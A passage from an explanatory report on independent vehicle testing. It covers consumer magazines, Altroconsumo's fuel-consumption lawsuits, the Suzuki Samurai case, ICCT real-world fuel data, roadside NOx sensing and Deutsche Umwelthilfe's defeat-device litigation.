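The company's statements about tyres are less careful. In publicity for a podcast, Emissions Analytics says that tyres generate "1,000 times more emissions than the tailpipe". This can't be literally true, because the company's own figure for the average Euro 6 car is 181 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. A thousand times that would be 181 kilograms of rubber per kilometre, several times the weight of a set of tyres.

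The claim makes sense only as a comparison of particle mass. Even then, the ratio is so high partly because filters remove most particles from modern exhaust. The ratio is also a poor guide to the relative harm to health. Much of the rubber tyres shed is too coarse to stay in the air for long, while exhaust particles are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Exhaust also contains NOx, which tyres do not produce.

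Tyre wear is a real source of pollution, and heavier cars tend to produce more of it. But Emissions Analytics gains from public concern about tyres because it sells tests of them. Molden has also co-written a book, *Critical Mass*, which the company says proposes taxing cars by weight and distance driven. The thousandfold figure and the 39 percent headline both set measurements beside something not directly comparable. These comparisons are reasons to be wary of the company's publicity, but they don't show that its exhaust measurements are wrong.

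Molden's podcast partner is Oliver Schmidt, the Volkswagen manager who wrote the e-mail about whether to be honest with regulators. According to McElroy's *Oliver Schmidt, Out of Prison and Back on Autoline* (2022), Schmidt served time in an American federal prison for his part in the scandal. Emissions Analytics' *Molden and Schmidt* introduces him as a "former Volkswagen executive", and elsewhere the company counts both men among the industry's "most experienced independent analysts".

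Emissions Analytics asks the public to trust it because it is independent. It weakens that appeal by also calling Schmidt independent, since he went to prison for helping a carmaker deceive regulators. His inside knowledge of that deception could still make him a valuable podcast guest, and the podcast can't have influenced the main NOx findings, which came years before it began.

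## Consumer magazines and consumer associations

Emissions Analytics sold data to the carmakers it rated. Consumer magazines and associations get most of their money from car buyers, so they have little reason to go easy on a manufacturer. In 2012 the American magazine Consumer Reports found that two Ford hybrids fell about 20 percent short of their official fuel economy, and Ford later lowered both figures. An Italian association made a similar accusation against Volkswagen, but after six years in court it accepted that the official figures were within the rules.

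### Paid for by readers

Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes Consumer Reports, began testing products in 1936. It accepts no advertising and relies mainly on subscriptions and donations. Tannenbaum (2003) reported in *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* that the organization had tested about 2,000 vehicles by then.

Consumer Reports staff buy cars from dealers at retail prices without saying who they work for, and test them at the magazine's own track in Connecticut. This keeps out specially prepared cars, as in the crash tests that IIHS runs itself.

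Testers funded by readers can also be tempted to produce alarming results, because these can attract subscribers and donors. Suzuki later made this argument in court. Before buying a car, readers want to know how it brakes and handles and how much fuel it uses, but they have less reason to pay for measurements of its exhaust, which mostly harms other people.

### Two Ford hybrids rated at 47 miles per gallon

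Ford advertised its 2013 Fusion Hybrid sedan and C-Max Hybrid wagon at 47 miles per gallon in the city, on the highway and overall. In December 2012 Consumer Reports published results from its own driving, in which the Fusion averaged 39 and the C-Max 37, according to Fox Business' *Ford hybrids fall short of fuel economy claims*. Both results were still very good for cars of their size.

Consumer Reports could show that the shortfall was unusual because it had tested many other cars in the same way. Jake Fisher, its director of auto testing, told WardsAuto that about 80 percent of them came within 2 miles per gallon of the official figure. On the highway, the cars almost always matched or beat the official figure, but *Ford Hybrids' Gas Mileage Lower Than Claimed* (Ausick, 2012) reported that the C-Max got only 38 miles per gallon. If the magazine's test had been harsher than the official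 one, most cars would have fallen well short.

Ford replied that early customers reported a range of figures, some above 47 mpg, and that driving style affects the result, according to ABC News Radio's *Ford Hybrids Not Living Up to MPG Claims?* (2012). Both points are reasonable, since a gentle driver can get much better mileage from a hybrid. But they don't explain why the official figure for these two cars should represent their gentlest drivers, when the official figures for most other cars were close to the magazine's results.

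An EPA rule partly explains the C-Max case. It allowed a carmaker to test one model and use the result for others with the same engine, transmission and test weight. Ford had tested the Fusion and used its figure for the C-Max, which is taller and meets more air resistance. The rule worked well enough for conventional cars, but a hybrid uses so little fuel that a small difference in shape changes its fuel consumption by a larger percentage.

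Ford lowered the C-Max figure in August 2013 and offered owners compensation. In June 2014 it lowered the figures for both cars, because it had miscalculated the resistance that the dynamometer should imitate. The table gives the combined city and highway figures in miles per gallon.

| Model | Official, 2012 | Consumer Reports, 2012 | Official, August 2013 | Official, June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
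| C-Max Hybrid | 47 | 37 | 43 | 40 |
| Fusion Hybrid | 47 | 39 | 47 | 42 |

The magazine's results were closer to the final official figures than Ford's original claims were. They also put the two cars in the right order, although Ford had given both the same rating.

Consumer Reports' *Ford C-Max Hybrid Mileage Downgrade* presents the first correction as a result of the magazine's tests. The magazine deserves some credit, but owners had also complained, and Ford attributed the second correction to its own error. Ford was legally allowed to use the Fusion's result for the C-Max, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company set out to mislead buyers. In 2013, the EPA said it would propose new labelling rules to address the problem.

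Official checks had seldom caught such errors. A month before the magazine's report, the EPA had made Hyundai and Kia correct the fuel economy labels on several models. According to Ausick, the agency said this was only the second time in a dozen years that it had found incorrect label values.

### Volkswagen diesels held in test mode

After Volkswagen admitted its cheating in September 2015, owners wanted to know whether a repair would make their cars slower or less fuel-efficient. Consumer Reports tried to find out by driving two diesels on the road with their software operating as it would in an official test. The cars were a 2011 Jetta SportWagen with a NOx trap and a 2015 Jetta that used urea.

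On a two-wheel dynamometer, the front wheels turn while the rear wheels stay still. To imitate this, the testers disabled the rear wheel sensor after pressing the accelerator five times in a row, according to autoevolution. They then measured acceleration and fuel economy. Green Car Reports adds that they repeated each loop with different drivers and corrected the results for temperature.

The older car took 10.5 seconds to reach 60 miles an hour, compared with 9.9 in its normal mode. Its highway fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon, so it would burn about 26 more gallons over 15,000 highway miles. The 2015 car was only a tenth of a second slower, according to the motoring website Pistonudos, and its fuel economy fell by less.

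The difference between the cars is plausible, because cleaning a NOx trap uses extra fuel, whereas a urea system mainly uses more urea. But Consumer Reports did not measure the exhaust, so it could not prove that either car had entered test mode. A difference of a tenth of a second could easily be chance, and disabling a wheel sensor might have affected other systems.

The results were also only a rough guide to how a repaired car would perform, because Volkswagen could have changed the hardware as well as the software. But they gave buyers an idea of how much the cheating had improved their fuel economy. An owner of the older Jetta had been getting about 9 percent more miles per gallon on the highway than the car delivered in what was probably its clean mode.

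### Altroconsumo repeats the official test

After drivers complained about their cars' fuel consumption, the Italian consumer association Altroconsumo tried to reproduce the official figures. Between March and July 2014 it paid Innovhub, a laboratory near Milan, to put a diesel Volkswagen Golf and a petrol Fiat Panda through the NEDC. Altroconsumo is a member of BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, whose *Questions & Answer* (2014) describes this as the first time an independent consumer organisation had run the official fuel test on carmakers' vehicles.

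The association wanted to know how far a carmaker could lower the result by exploiting allowances. A carmaker might overinflate the tyres, tape over the gaps around the doors or use special oil. Innovhub therefore tested each car under settings that should give low fuel consumption and again under settings that should give high consumption.

Even with the favourable settings, the Golf used 5.3 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with the 3.8 that Volkswagen declared. The Panda used at least 18 percent more than its declared 5.2 litres. Altroconsumo put the Golf's excess at about 50 percent, but 5.3 is 39 percent more than 3.8. BEUC's estimate that the gap could cost a Golf driver €509 a year seems to be based on the higher percentage. The measured figures imply roughly €400.

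BEUC's *Class actions launched against Fiat and Volkswagen scams* (2015) reported that Altroconsumo filed separate class actions against Fiat and Volkswagen in February 2015. Volkswagen replied that it had published exactly the figures the German authorities had certified. TÜV Nord, a technical service, had supervised the certification test. Volkswagen also objected that Altroconsumo had tested a former rental car without Volkswagen or any public official present.

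A court in Venice rejected the class action (order reproduced in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Volkswagen ed emissioni inquinanti*, 2016). The judges accepted that Golf buyers had enough in common to sue together, but they objected to the evidence, above all to how Innovhub had set up its dynamometer.

The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as air and tyres would on a road. To find the right resistance, a carmaker can measure how quickly the car slows down as it coasts to a stop on a test track. Volkswagen had used values from such a test, but Innovhub used standard values from the regulations because Altroconsumo thought the coasting procedure was poorly defined and its results hard to interpret.

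Leaving out the coasting tests was a serious weakness, because they gave carmakers some of their best opportunities to lower an official result. BEUC was therefore wrong to say that the laboratory had fully exploited the loopholes. Altroconsumo could not tell how much of the gap the coasting tests explained, and it could not show that Volkswagen had broken the rules.

Altroconsumo had asked the court to order disclosure of the full approval test records and to appoint an independent expert. The judges refused because the association had not first produced adequate evidence of misconduct, but the best evidence of how Volkswagen had run its test was in those records. The court ordered Altroconsumo to pay two-thirds of the legal costs and display the decision on its home page for 60 days.

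Reuters reported that an appeals court later admitted the case. The Venice court appointed experts, who found that the Golf's consumption and carbon dioxide figures were within the variation that the NEDC allowed. According to Altroconsumo (2021), the two sides ended the case amicably in February 2021. The association had little reason to publish a finding against its own case unless the experts had reached it, so its account is fairly strong evidence that the Golf's figures were lawful.

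The Panda case began in much the same way. A Turin court refused the case in July 2015 because it thought lawful differences in the test settings explained the gap. An appeals court overturned that decision in November, according to BEUC's *Italian Court gives green light to fuel consumption action against Fiat* (2015). Barry reported for the Associated Press, in *Italian court allows Fiat fuel efficiency class action*, that the association wanted €239 a year for each owner and that Fiat Chrysler declined to comment.

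Altroconsumo had a stronger case when it criticized the NEDC, because a car can meet a lenient test and still use far more fuel than its buyer expects. In their joint statement, Volkswagen and Altroconsumo gave consumer associations some of the credit for the EU's switch to the stricter WLTP.

### Electric range in 2025

Altroconsumo used a different approach in a recent dispute over electric cars. In February 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also protects consumers from misleading advertising, opened a case against Stellantis, the company that now owns Fiat and Jeep. It suspected that Stellantis had given buyers misleading or incomplete information about its electric cars' range, how much capacity the batteries would lose and what the battery warranty covered.

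Altroconsumo joined the proceedings. The authority's officials inspected the company's premises and collected internal documents and customers' complaints, which the association could not do in the Golf case. They also found that the company's website had no page explaining in detail why a car's range might fall short of its WLTP figure.

In December 2025 Italy's competition authority made a set of promises by Stellantis legally binding (Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato, 2025). The company must explain how the test determines range and give percentages for the main factors that reduce it. It must also provide an online tool that estimates range for different temperatures, routes and driving styles, with the heating or air conditioning on or off. The tool will also account for the battery's age and the car's load.

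The authority closed the case without finding an infringement. The case concerned what Stellantis told buyers about the official range, and the authority did not accuse the company of manipulating the test. Better information would help buyers even if every WLTP figure were correct, because no single number can describe a car's range in both summer and winter.

### The Mercedes that overturned

On 21 October 1997 the Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld tested the Mercedes-Benz A-Class, a new small car, for the European Car of the Year contest. According to dpa's *Cars are safer today, thanks to Mercedes-Benz's infamous elk test* (2018), the test imitated a driver swerving to avoid an elk. The car turned over. No official approval test at the time included such a manoeuvre.

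The magazine's editor described the method in *Baby Benz tests*, a letter published in The Independent. The team drove every car with only the driver aboard and again with the maximum load its maker allowed, starting slowly and increasing the speed. They tested the A-Class on dry asphalt at an airfield near Stockholm, carrying five people and 75 kilograms of lead-filled bags. It began to handle badly at about 50 kilometres an hour and overturned at about 60.

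The editor was replying to *Motoring*, a sceptical article by Gavin Green in The Independent. Green had written that the car carried 800 pounds of luggage, almost five times the weight the editor gave. He also pointed out that an estimated 1,400 journalists had already driven the A-Class, apparently without criticising its stability, and that the TÜV had praised its handling. These points are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because an ordinary test drive would not include a sudden swerve with five people in the car.

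The editor said that no other car had behaved as badly in decades of tests on hundreds of models. As with the Ford hybrids, this record made it easier to blame the car instead of the test. The magazine had also kept the extra weight low in the boot, which made the car more stable than a more typical load would have.

Burrell (1997) reported in *Cars* that Daimler-Benz had stopped delivering the A-Class by mid-November. The company changed the suspension and made electronic stability control standard. Few small cars then had this system, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. The EU has since made it compulsory on new cars.

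The Mercedes A-Class shows a simpler benefit of outside testing. Teknikens Värld found a dangerous fault by testing a swerve that regulators did not require, using cones on an airfield. Mercedes had not gamed a test, since there was no official swerve test. The result was also easy to believe, because anyone could understand a photograph of an overturned car without interpreting measurements.

### One car of each model

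Magazines usually test only one example of a model. If that car has a fault, its result may not be typical of the model. An unusually large difference makes the result more convincing, and so does a long record of results for other cars. The Ford and Mercedes tests had both. Altroconsumo also found a large difference, but had no comparable set of earlier tests to show how its laboratory settings affected the results.

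Pollution was harder for magazines to investigate than fuel economy or handling, because a PEMS is expensive and needs trained operators. Some larger consumer organisations, such as the German motoring club ADAC, did measure exhaust, but the magazine Auto Bild relied on other people's measurements for a story about a BMW diesel. Consumer Reports could measure the Jettas' fuel use in what was probably test mode, but not their NOx emissions.

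### Suzuki's lawsuit against Consumers Union

A tester that publishes a damaging result also has to be able to defend it in court. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, "Not Acceptable" because it rolled over too easily. Sales plummeted, and Suzuki stopped selling the car in the United States in 1995. A year later, after the magazine mentioned the finding again in an anniversary issue, the company sued Consumers Union for $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

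Consumer Reports drove the Suzuki Samurai through a course of cones that imitated an emergency lane change, and then through a shorter one with sharper turns. Suzuki accused the testers of designing the second course to tip the car because they knew it would not tip easily on the first. A former employee claimed to have heard a colleague say, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will," and videotapes recorded people cheering when the car tipped up.

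Suzuki argued that Consumers Union needed a sensational story to help pay for new offices. Suzuki also accused the organization of using the story to raise money and recruit subscribers, in a list of allegations that The Auto Channel (2002) published.

Consumers Union answered in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) that staff had also cheered during runs in which the car stayed upright. The trial judge had found it undisputed that nobody told employees to manipulate the test. Consumers Union also pointed to other publications' critical reviews of the Samurai and to more than 200 rollover deaths.

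The evidence about the car itself was mixed. Consumers Union had put 136 vehicles through the short course by mid-2003, and only the Samurai and two others had the Samurai's problem, according to The Auto Channel (2003), so the course evidently did not tip every tall vehicle. But the federal road-safety agency criticised the test because human drivers steer differently from one run to the next, and it used robots in its own rollover tests to avoid this.

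The number of deaths can't settle the question without a comparison with similar cars. Government studies found that the Samurai's rollover record on the road was within the range for other utility vehicles. Consumers Union may have been right that the car could tip over, but its test probably exaggerated how much worse the Samurai was than its rivals.

American law protects critics in such cases, so Suzuki had to show that Consumers Union had published a statement it knew was false or had recklessly ignored whether it was true. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2000, but an appeals court decided in 2002 that a jury should hear it. The majority thought it plausible that Consumers Union had rigged the test for financial gain.

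When the full appeals court refused to reconsider in 2003, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent for eleven judges. He warned that the majority's ruling would let "a band of determined lawyers" discredit any worthwhile product review at trial. He also found it incomprehensible that a court could treat a review as malicious when the review fully disclosed its method. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

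The two sides settled in July 2004. Suzuki received no money, and Consumers Union stood by its test. In their joint statement, included in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), they clarified that the Samurai "easily" rolled over only in the severe turns of the short course, not in routine driving. They also agreed not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising.

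By the summer of 2003 Consumers Union had spent $5 million to $6 million on its defence, at least 70 times what the ICCT paid for the West Virginia study. According to *This Day In History*, Isuzu had brought a similar case over its Trooper SUV, and Consumers Union won it before a jury in 2000.

In 2002, a California appeals court dismissed a lightbulb distributor's claim against Consumers Union because its magazine had described how it tested the bulbs and had made no false statements. Consumers Union had been just as open about its method in the Suzuki case, but that litigation still lasted eight years. Its lawyer told Tannenbaum that the cost had not changed how it tested products, but a smaller publisher might have had to withdraw its findings long before a trial.

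## Drivers' fuel records, roadside sensors and court cases in Europe

Altroconsumo tested one Golf and one Panda, so Volkswagen could object to the particular car and to the laboratory's roller settings. The ICCT avoided both objections by collecting fuel records that hundreds of thousands of drivers had kept for their own use. Other groups measured exhaust from the roadside, and a German environmental association sued the authority that had approved Volkswagen's repaired software.

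### Fuel records from 1.3 million cars

Burning a litre of fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so anyone who records a car's fuel and mileage is also measuring those emissions. The German website Spritmonitor has helped drivers keep these records since 2001. A driver fills the tank to the top once, then enters the mileage and the litres bought at each later refill.

The ICCT first analysed these records in 2012, with 28,000 cars, and later published a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. The sixth report (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources from eight countries. Data on most of the 1.3 million cars came from Spritmonitor, a similar British website, a leasing company and firms that issue fuel cards to company-car drivers. Magazines, motoring clubs and Emissions Analytics added several thousand road tests. Manufacturers had supplied at least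 600 of the cars in those tests, too few to affect the overall average.

For each Spritmonitor car, the researchers divided the total fuel by the total distance and compared the result with the official figure. They left out cars with less than 1,500 kilometres on record and those with implausible values. To get a single figure for each year, they averaged private and company cars separately and gave the two groups equal weight, because each makes up about half of new car sales in Europe.

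Cars from 2001 used 8 percent more fuel than their official figures, and cars from 2016 used 40 percent more. The gap then stopped growing. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a later ICCT analysis (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the gap at 4 percent in 2001 and 37 percent in 2016, so the increase is clear even though the exact level is uncertain by a few points.

An example in *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) shows what this meant for the climate. The average new car in the EU officially emitted 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001. The gap in Spritmonitor's data that year was 8 percent, so the real figure was about 184 grams (170 × 1.08). In 2014 the official figure was 123 grams and the gap was 37 percent, so the real figure was about 168 grams. Official emissions had fallen by 47 grams per kilometre, but real emissions had fallen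 by only about 16.

### Were the drivers typical?

People who log every refill may be unusually thrifty, which would make the gap look too small. They may also have signed up because their car's fuel consumption annoyed them, which would make it look too large.

Tietge and colleagues checked this against the German Mobility Panel, a survey for the transport ministry. The survey recruits households to represent the population and asks them to keep a fuel log for eight weeks. The panel's gap was 9 percent for cars built in 2001 and 36 percent for cars built in 2017, compared with 7 and 37 percent on Spritmonitor. The panel included only 26 cars built in 2017, but the two sources also agreed closely for cars built in 2016, at 39 and 38 percent.

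Driving style can't explain the increase either. Spritmonitor's users can mark their driving as economical, balanced or speedy, and the gap grew for all three groups. In 2014 even the economical drivers used 29 percent more fuel than the official figure.

Part of the growth in the percentage gap is arithmetic, because the same number of extra grams becomes a larger percentage as official emissions fall. This effect is small. If the difference had stayed at its 2001 level of about 15 grams, the gap would have grown from 8 percent to 12 percent by 2014, but it reached 37 percent.

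The gap tended to jump when a carmaker introduced a new generation of a model or a major update, which required a new official test, and then level off. The Volkswagen Passat's gap, for example, jumped after an update in 2010 and again after a new generation arrived in 2014. This timing is the best clue to the cause, because drivers had no reason to change their habits at those moments. The explanation must therefore lie in the new cars or in how their makers tested them.

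### How much came from exploited allowances

The ICCT and Element Energy, a British consultancy, tried to separate the causes in a study for the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government. The carmakers' methods were often crude. According to the Committee's *Vehicle emissions testing* (2015), the rules allowed them to bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction and to leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo.

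The table gives the study's estimates for 2014, as Tietge and colleagues summarise them.

| Cause | Examples | Share of the gap in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances in measuring the car's resistance on a track | Choice of tyres and track, preparation of the car | About a quarter |
| Allowances in the laboratory test | Battery charge, special driving techniques, parts that differ from those in production cars | More than half |
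| Technology that works better in the test than on the road | Systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary | About a tenth |
| Equipment that the test ignores or mostly ignores | Air conditioning, entertainment systems | About a tenth |

By this estimate, exploited allowances explain roughly three-quarters of the gap. The track measurements are the coasting tests that Altroconsumo's laboratory had left out.

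The separate causes added up to a gap of about 35 percent, close to what private drivers had recorded. The match is encouraging, but the estimates relied partly on expert judgement, and the ICCT already knew the size of the gap it was trying to explain. A review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, attributes less to the test procedure, stating that the procedure's margins contribute 10 to 20 percent to a gap of about 40 percent. Even if this means percentage points, the margins would explain at most half of the gap.

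The fuel records could not show that any carmaker had broken the law, and most of the methods in the table were legal. But the methods cost drivers and governments money. Tietge and colleagues estimate that an average customer spent about €400 a year more on fuel than expected. They also cite an estimate that 11 governments lost about €10 billion in vehicle taxes in 2016 because they taxed cars by their official emissions.

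It is unclear why the gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had already met that year's carbon dioxide target, so they had less need for low test results. They may also have run out of allowances to exploit, or become more cautious after the Volkswagen scandal.

### Fuel meters and plug-in hybrids

Since 2021 the EU has required new cars with combustion engines to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages and vehicle inspectors read the meters if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Manufacturers and national authorities pass the readings to the European Commission, and the European Environment Agency publishes them, so anyone can analyse them. Unlike drivers' own logs, however, much of the data passes through the manufacturers first.

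Díaz and colleagues used readings from about eight million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, emitted 18 to 19 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the WLTP test. The gap is much smaller than it was under the NEDC, but it has started to grow again.

Spritmonitor's data showed a gap of only 11 to 12 percent for the same years. Its users mostly own private cars and may drive more economically than average, so their records probably understated the gap. Both sources showed the gap growing slightly.

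The meters showed a far larger gap for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Their official figure depends heavily on the utility factor, the share of driving that the test assumes is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the test assumes 80 percent electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only a quarter of the distance on electricity, the real figure is about 112 grams.

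On average, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 percent more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 percent more, or about five times the official amount. The gap widened mainly because the official figures fell. According to *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, an analysis by the German research project Ariadne, the official consumption of petrol plug-in hybrids fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres per 100 kilometres between 2021 and 2023, while their real consumption rose slightly, to between 6.0 and 6.2 litres.

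Plug-in hybrids save much less fuel than the official figures imply. A study by three German research institutes, described in Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, puts their real consumption at 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, compared with about 7 for conventional cars. That is a saving of about a sixth, while the official figures imply a saving of more than three-quarters.

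The readings for recent cars are incomplete, covering at most 16 percent of those registered in 2023. When the first results came out, the Commission warned that they were not yet broad or representative enough for firm conclusions, according to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*. A more representative sample might change the average somewhat, but is unlikely to remove a fivefold difference. The ICCT's 2019 report had already found that about 11,000 plug-in hybrids with Dutch fuel cards emitted 221 percent more than their official figures under the old test.

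Carmakers did not have to cheat to produce this gap, because the test credits them with electric driving even if the owner never plugs the car in. The EU plans to adjust the utility factor in 2027, but the carmakers' association, ACEA, wants to cancel the change, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

Transport & Environment (T&E) is a campaign group that opposes concessions for plug-in hybrids, so it has a stake in the argument. But it uses the same public data as the researchers and gets similar results. For cars registered in 2024, it found average emissions of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test.

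### Reading exhaust from the roadside

Analysts can't work out a car's NOx emissions from fuel records, but they can measure them by remote sensing, without touching the car. A device beside the road sends a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing vehicle. Every gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the device can calculate the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide in the exhaust. A camera photographs the number plate, and analysts look up the make, model and emission standard in registration records.

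Exhaust thins out quickly in the air, but NOx and carbon dioxide thin out together, so the device measures the ratio between them. Analysts convert this ratio into grams of NOx per kilometre by multiplying it by the car's carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre. If a car emits 5 grams of NOx per kilogram of carbon dioxide, and 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, it emits 0.8 grams of NOx per kilometre, ten times the Euro 6 diesel limit. If the analysts used an official carbon dioxide figure of 115 grams instead, they would get only 0.58. The gap between official and real-world figures in the fuel records can therefore make NOx estimates too low.

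A defeat device can't detect this kind of test, because the car is just driving in traffic. The tester doesn't need to buy or borrow a car. The results come from many cars of each model, so one faulty car has little effect on them.

Each roadside reading covers only a moment of driving. Diesels emit much of their NOx in short bursts, so a single reading may be high for a clean car or low for a dirty one. Averaging helps, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If single readings typically differ from a car model's true average by as much as the average itself, 25 readings leave a typical error of 20 percent, 100 leave 10 percent, and 400 leave 5 percent. A few dozen readings may be enough to identify a model that emits several times the limit, but ranking two similar models takes hundreds.

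Taking more readings at an unusual site, such as a steep hill, can't correct for the site's effect on emissions, so analysts also need measurements from different places. Like a PEMS, a roadside sensor can't show why a car's emissions are high.

The ICCT helped set up the Real Urban Emissions Initiative (TRUE) in 2017 to give cities this kind of data. The other founders, according to the TRUE Initiative (2018), were the FIA Foundation, a charity created by the international federation of motoring clubs; C40 Cities, a network of large cities; Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing; and Transport & Environment. The ICCT and the FIA Foundation now run it together. In London, TRUE found that diesel black cabs built to the Euro 5 standard emitted NOx at about ten times the limit, as much as cabs built to Euro 2.

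ICCT (2025) used TRUE's data to estimate that 16 million diesel vehicles still in use in Europe had suspicious emissions, "consistent with likely use of a prohibited defeat device". It described the emissions of 11 million of them as extreme. Carmakers sold about 53 million diesel cars in Europe between 2009 and 2019.

The 16 million vehicles are only suspected of having defeat devices. Nobody has examined the software of most of these models, and a badly designed or worn-out emission control can also produce high readings. Wear is unlikely to explain high readings across a whole model, but poor design is harder to rule out. Estimates also differ, and T&E's *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary* says that up to 19.1 million vehicles probably still have defeat devices.

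The emissions harm people's health however the courts rule. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air used TRUE and ICCT data to estimate that the suspicious emissions caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. This estimate comes from a model, so it is much less certain than the exhaust measurements.

### Deutsche Umwelthilfe goes to court

Measurements alone could not force an authority to withdraw an approval. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental association, tried to force withdrawals through the courts. It had also been testing diesels on the road with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) since 2016, and it published the results by model.

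Critics attacked the association's funding. Toyota, which sold many hybrids and few diesels in Germany, had donated to it for years. The association also looks for companies that break consumer rules, for example on energy labels, and charges them for its warnings. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2019 that the association was not abusing its right to do so. The Toyota donations are a more serious problem, because the association's damaging results about diesels could hurt Toyota's competitors.

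The court case concerned the software update that Volkswagen had developed to replace its illegal test recognition, and it did not depend on anyone trusting the association's measurements. The new software recirculated exhaust at the full rate only when it was above 15 °C outside. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the update on 20 June 2016, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

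Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that the temperature limit was a defeat device. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the software cut the recirculation rate to 85 percent at 10.4 °C, the average temperature in Germany in 2018. The car therefore used its full emission control only in warmer weather.

The German government replied that the temperature limit was legal and that the association had no right to sue. The administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein agreed that German law gave the association no such right, but asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law did.

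The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled on 8 November, in case C-873/19, that the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, requires countries to let authorised environmental associations challenge a vehicle approval that may break EU emission rules. The judges also read the engine-protection exception narrowly. According to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*, a defeat device must be strictly necessary to avoid "immediate risks" of damage or an accident. Keeping an engine cleaner over the years would not meet that test.

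An association that wins such a case can get the approval itself overturned, which is why the law firm Noerr wrote in *ECJ expands standing to bring an action to EU vehicle type approvals* that the ruling's importance "can hardly be overestimated". Unlike Altroconsumo, Deutsche Umwelthilfe did not need a carmaker's test records to begin, because it could challenge a decision the authority had already made.

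The Schleswig-Holstein court decided in the association's favour in February 2023, more than six years after the authority had approved the software.

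## Outside tests that were disputed, mistaken or missed the cheating

People remember the outside tests that exposed cheating, so outside testing looks more reliable than it is. When West Virginia University tested another carmaker's diesels, the company attacked both the method and the apparent sponsor. A German magazine's report, based on one drive, made BMW's shares fall sharply. Daihatsu and Mitsubishi broke the rules of Japan's official tests for decades without an outside tester noticing.

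### Five Fiat Chrysler diesels

In 2016 the university centre that had measured the Volkswagens three years earlier tested two Jeep Grand Cherokees and three Ram 1500 pickups. All five had the same 3.0-litre diesel engine and used urea to remove NOx. WVUToday reported that their average emissions on the road were 3 to 20 times the government standard. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, put the maximum slightly higher, at about 25 times the standard, for Rams on the highway. The 2015 Jeep emitted 4 to 8 times the standard in urban and rural driving.

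The engineers had improved their method since the Volkswagen study. They turned the speeds from their road routes into dynamometer cycles, so they could drive nearly the same pattern on the road and in the laboratory. The dynamometer did not simulate the hills, so the engine had less work to do in the laboratory. In general, the 2014 models emitted significantly more NOx on the road than on the dynamometer.

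In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing at least eight undisclosed devices in about 104,000 of these vehicles, and the Justice Department sued the company that May. Fiat Chrysler's response to the university's report is dated 30 June, so the study supported a case the government had already brought.

In that response, which Automotive Testing Technology International published, Fiat Chrysler said that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the tests for a lawsuit. It cited court filings and discussions with the university centre. If the company was right, the sponsor stood to gain from high readings, whereas the sponsor of the Volkswagen study had hoped for low ones. Fiat Chrysler also complained that the centre would not discuss its report. Experts in a lawsuit often have to keep quiet, but this makes it harder for others to check their work.

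The company's main argument was that the road results were not comparable with the laboratory standard. Besch and colleagues gave enough detail about their tests to check its objections:

| Fiat Chrysler's objection | What the university's figures show |
|---|---|
| Average speeds were more than 50 percent higher than in the official test | True of the highway route, at 88 kilometres an hour compared with 34; on the town route the average was 48, or 41 percent higher |
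| The vehicles carried 600 to 700 pounds more | Roughly right: 592 pounds more for the Ram and 711 for the Jeep, or 10 and 13 percent of the official test weight |
| The roads had hills | True: the highway route included a climb of about 400 metres over 8 kilometres |
| The university had modified vehicles to imitate a recall | The recall work concerned one 2014 Jeep and one 2014 Ram, not the other three vehicles |

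The extra weight is a poor explanation for such high emissions, because a BMW in the 2013 tests carried considerably more equipment and stayed close to the limit on ordinary roads. Hills are a better explanation, since the same BMW emitted more than nine times the limit on a mountain road. The highest Fiat Chrysler figure comes from the hilly highway route, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

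In its statement, the university accepted part of the company's argument. Dan Carder, the centre's director, said that an absolute comparison was impossible because the United States had no on-road standard for such vehicles. He would not have been surprised to see three or four times the laboratory emissions over a whole trip, so by his standard the low end of the university's range was not a sign of cheating. He said that a 20-fold increase pointed to "different emissions control strategies", but the researchers had not examined whether regulators had agreed to them.

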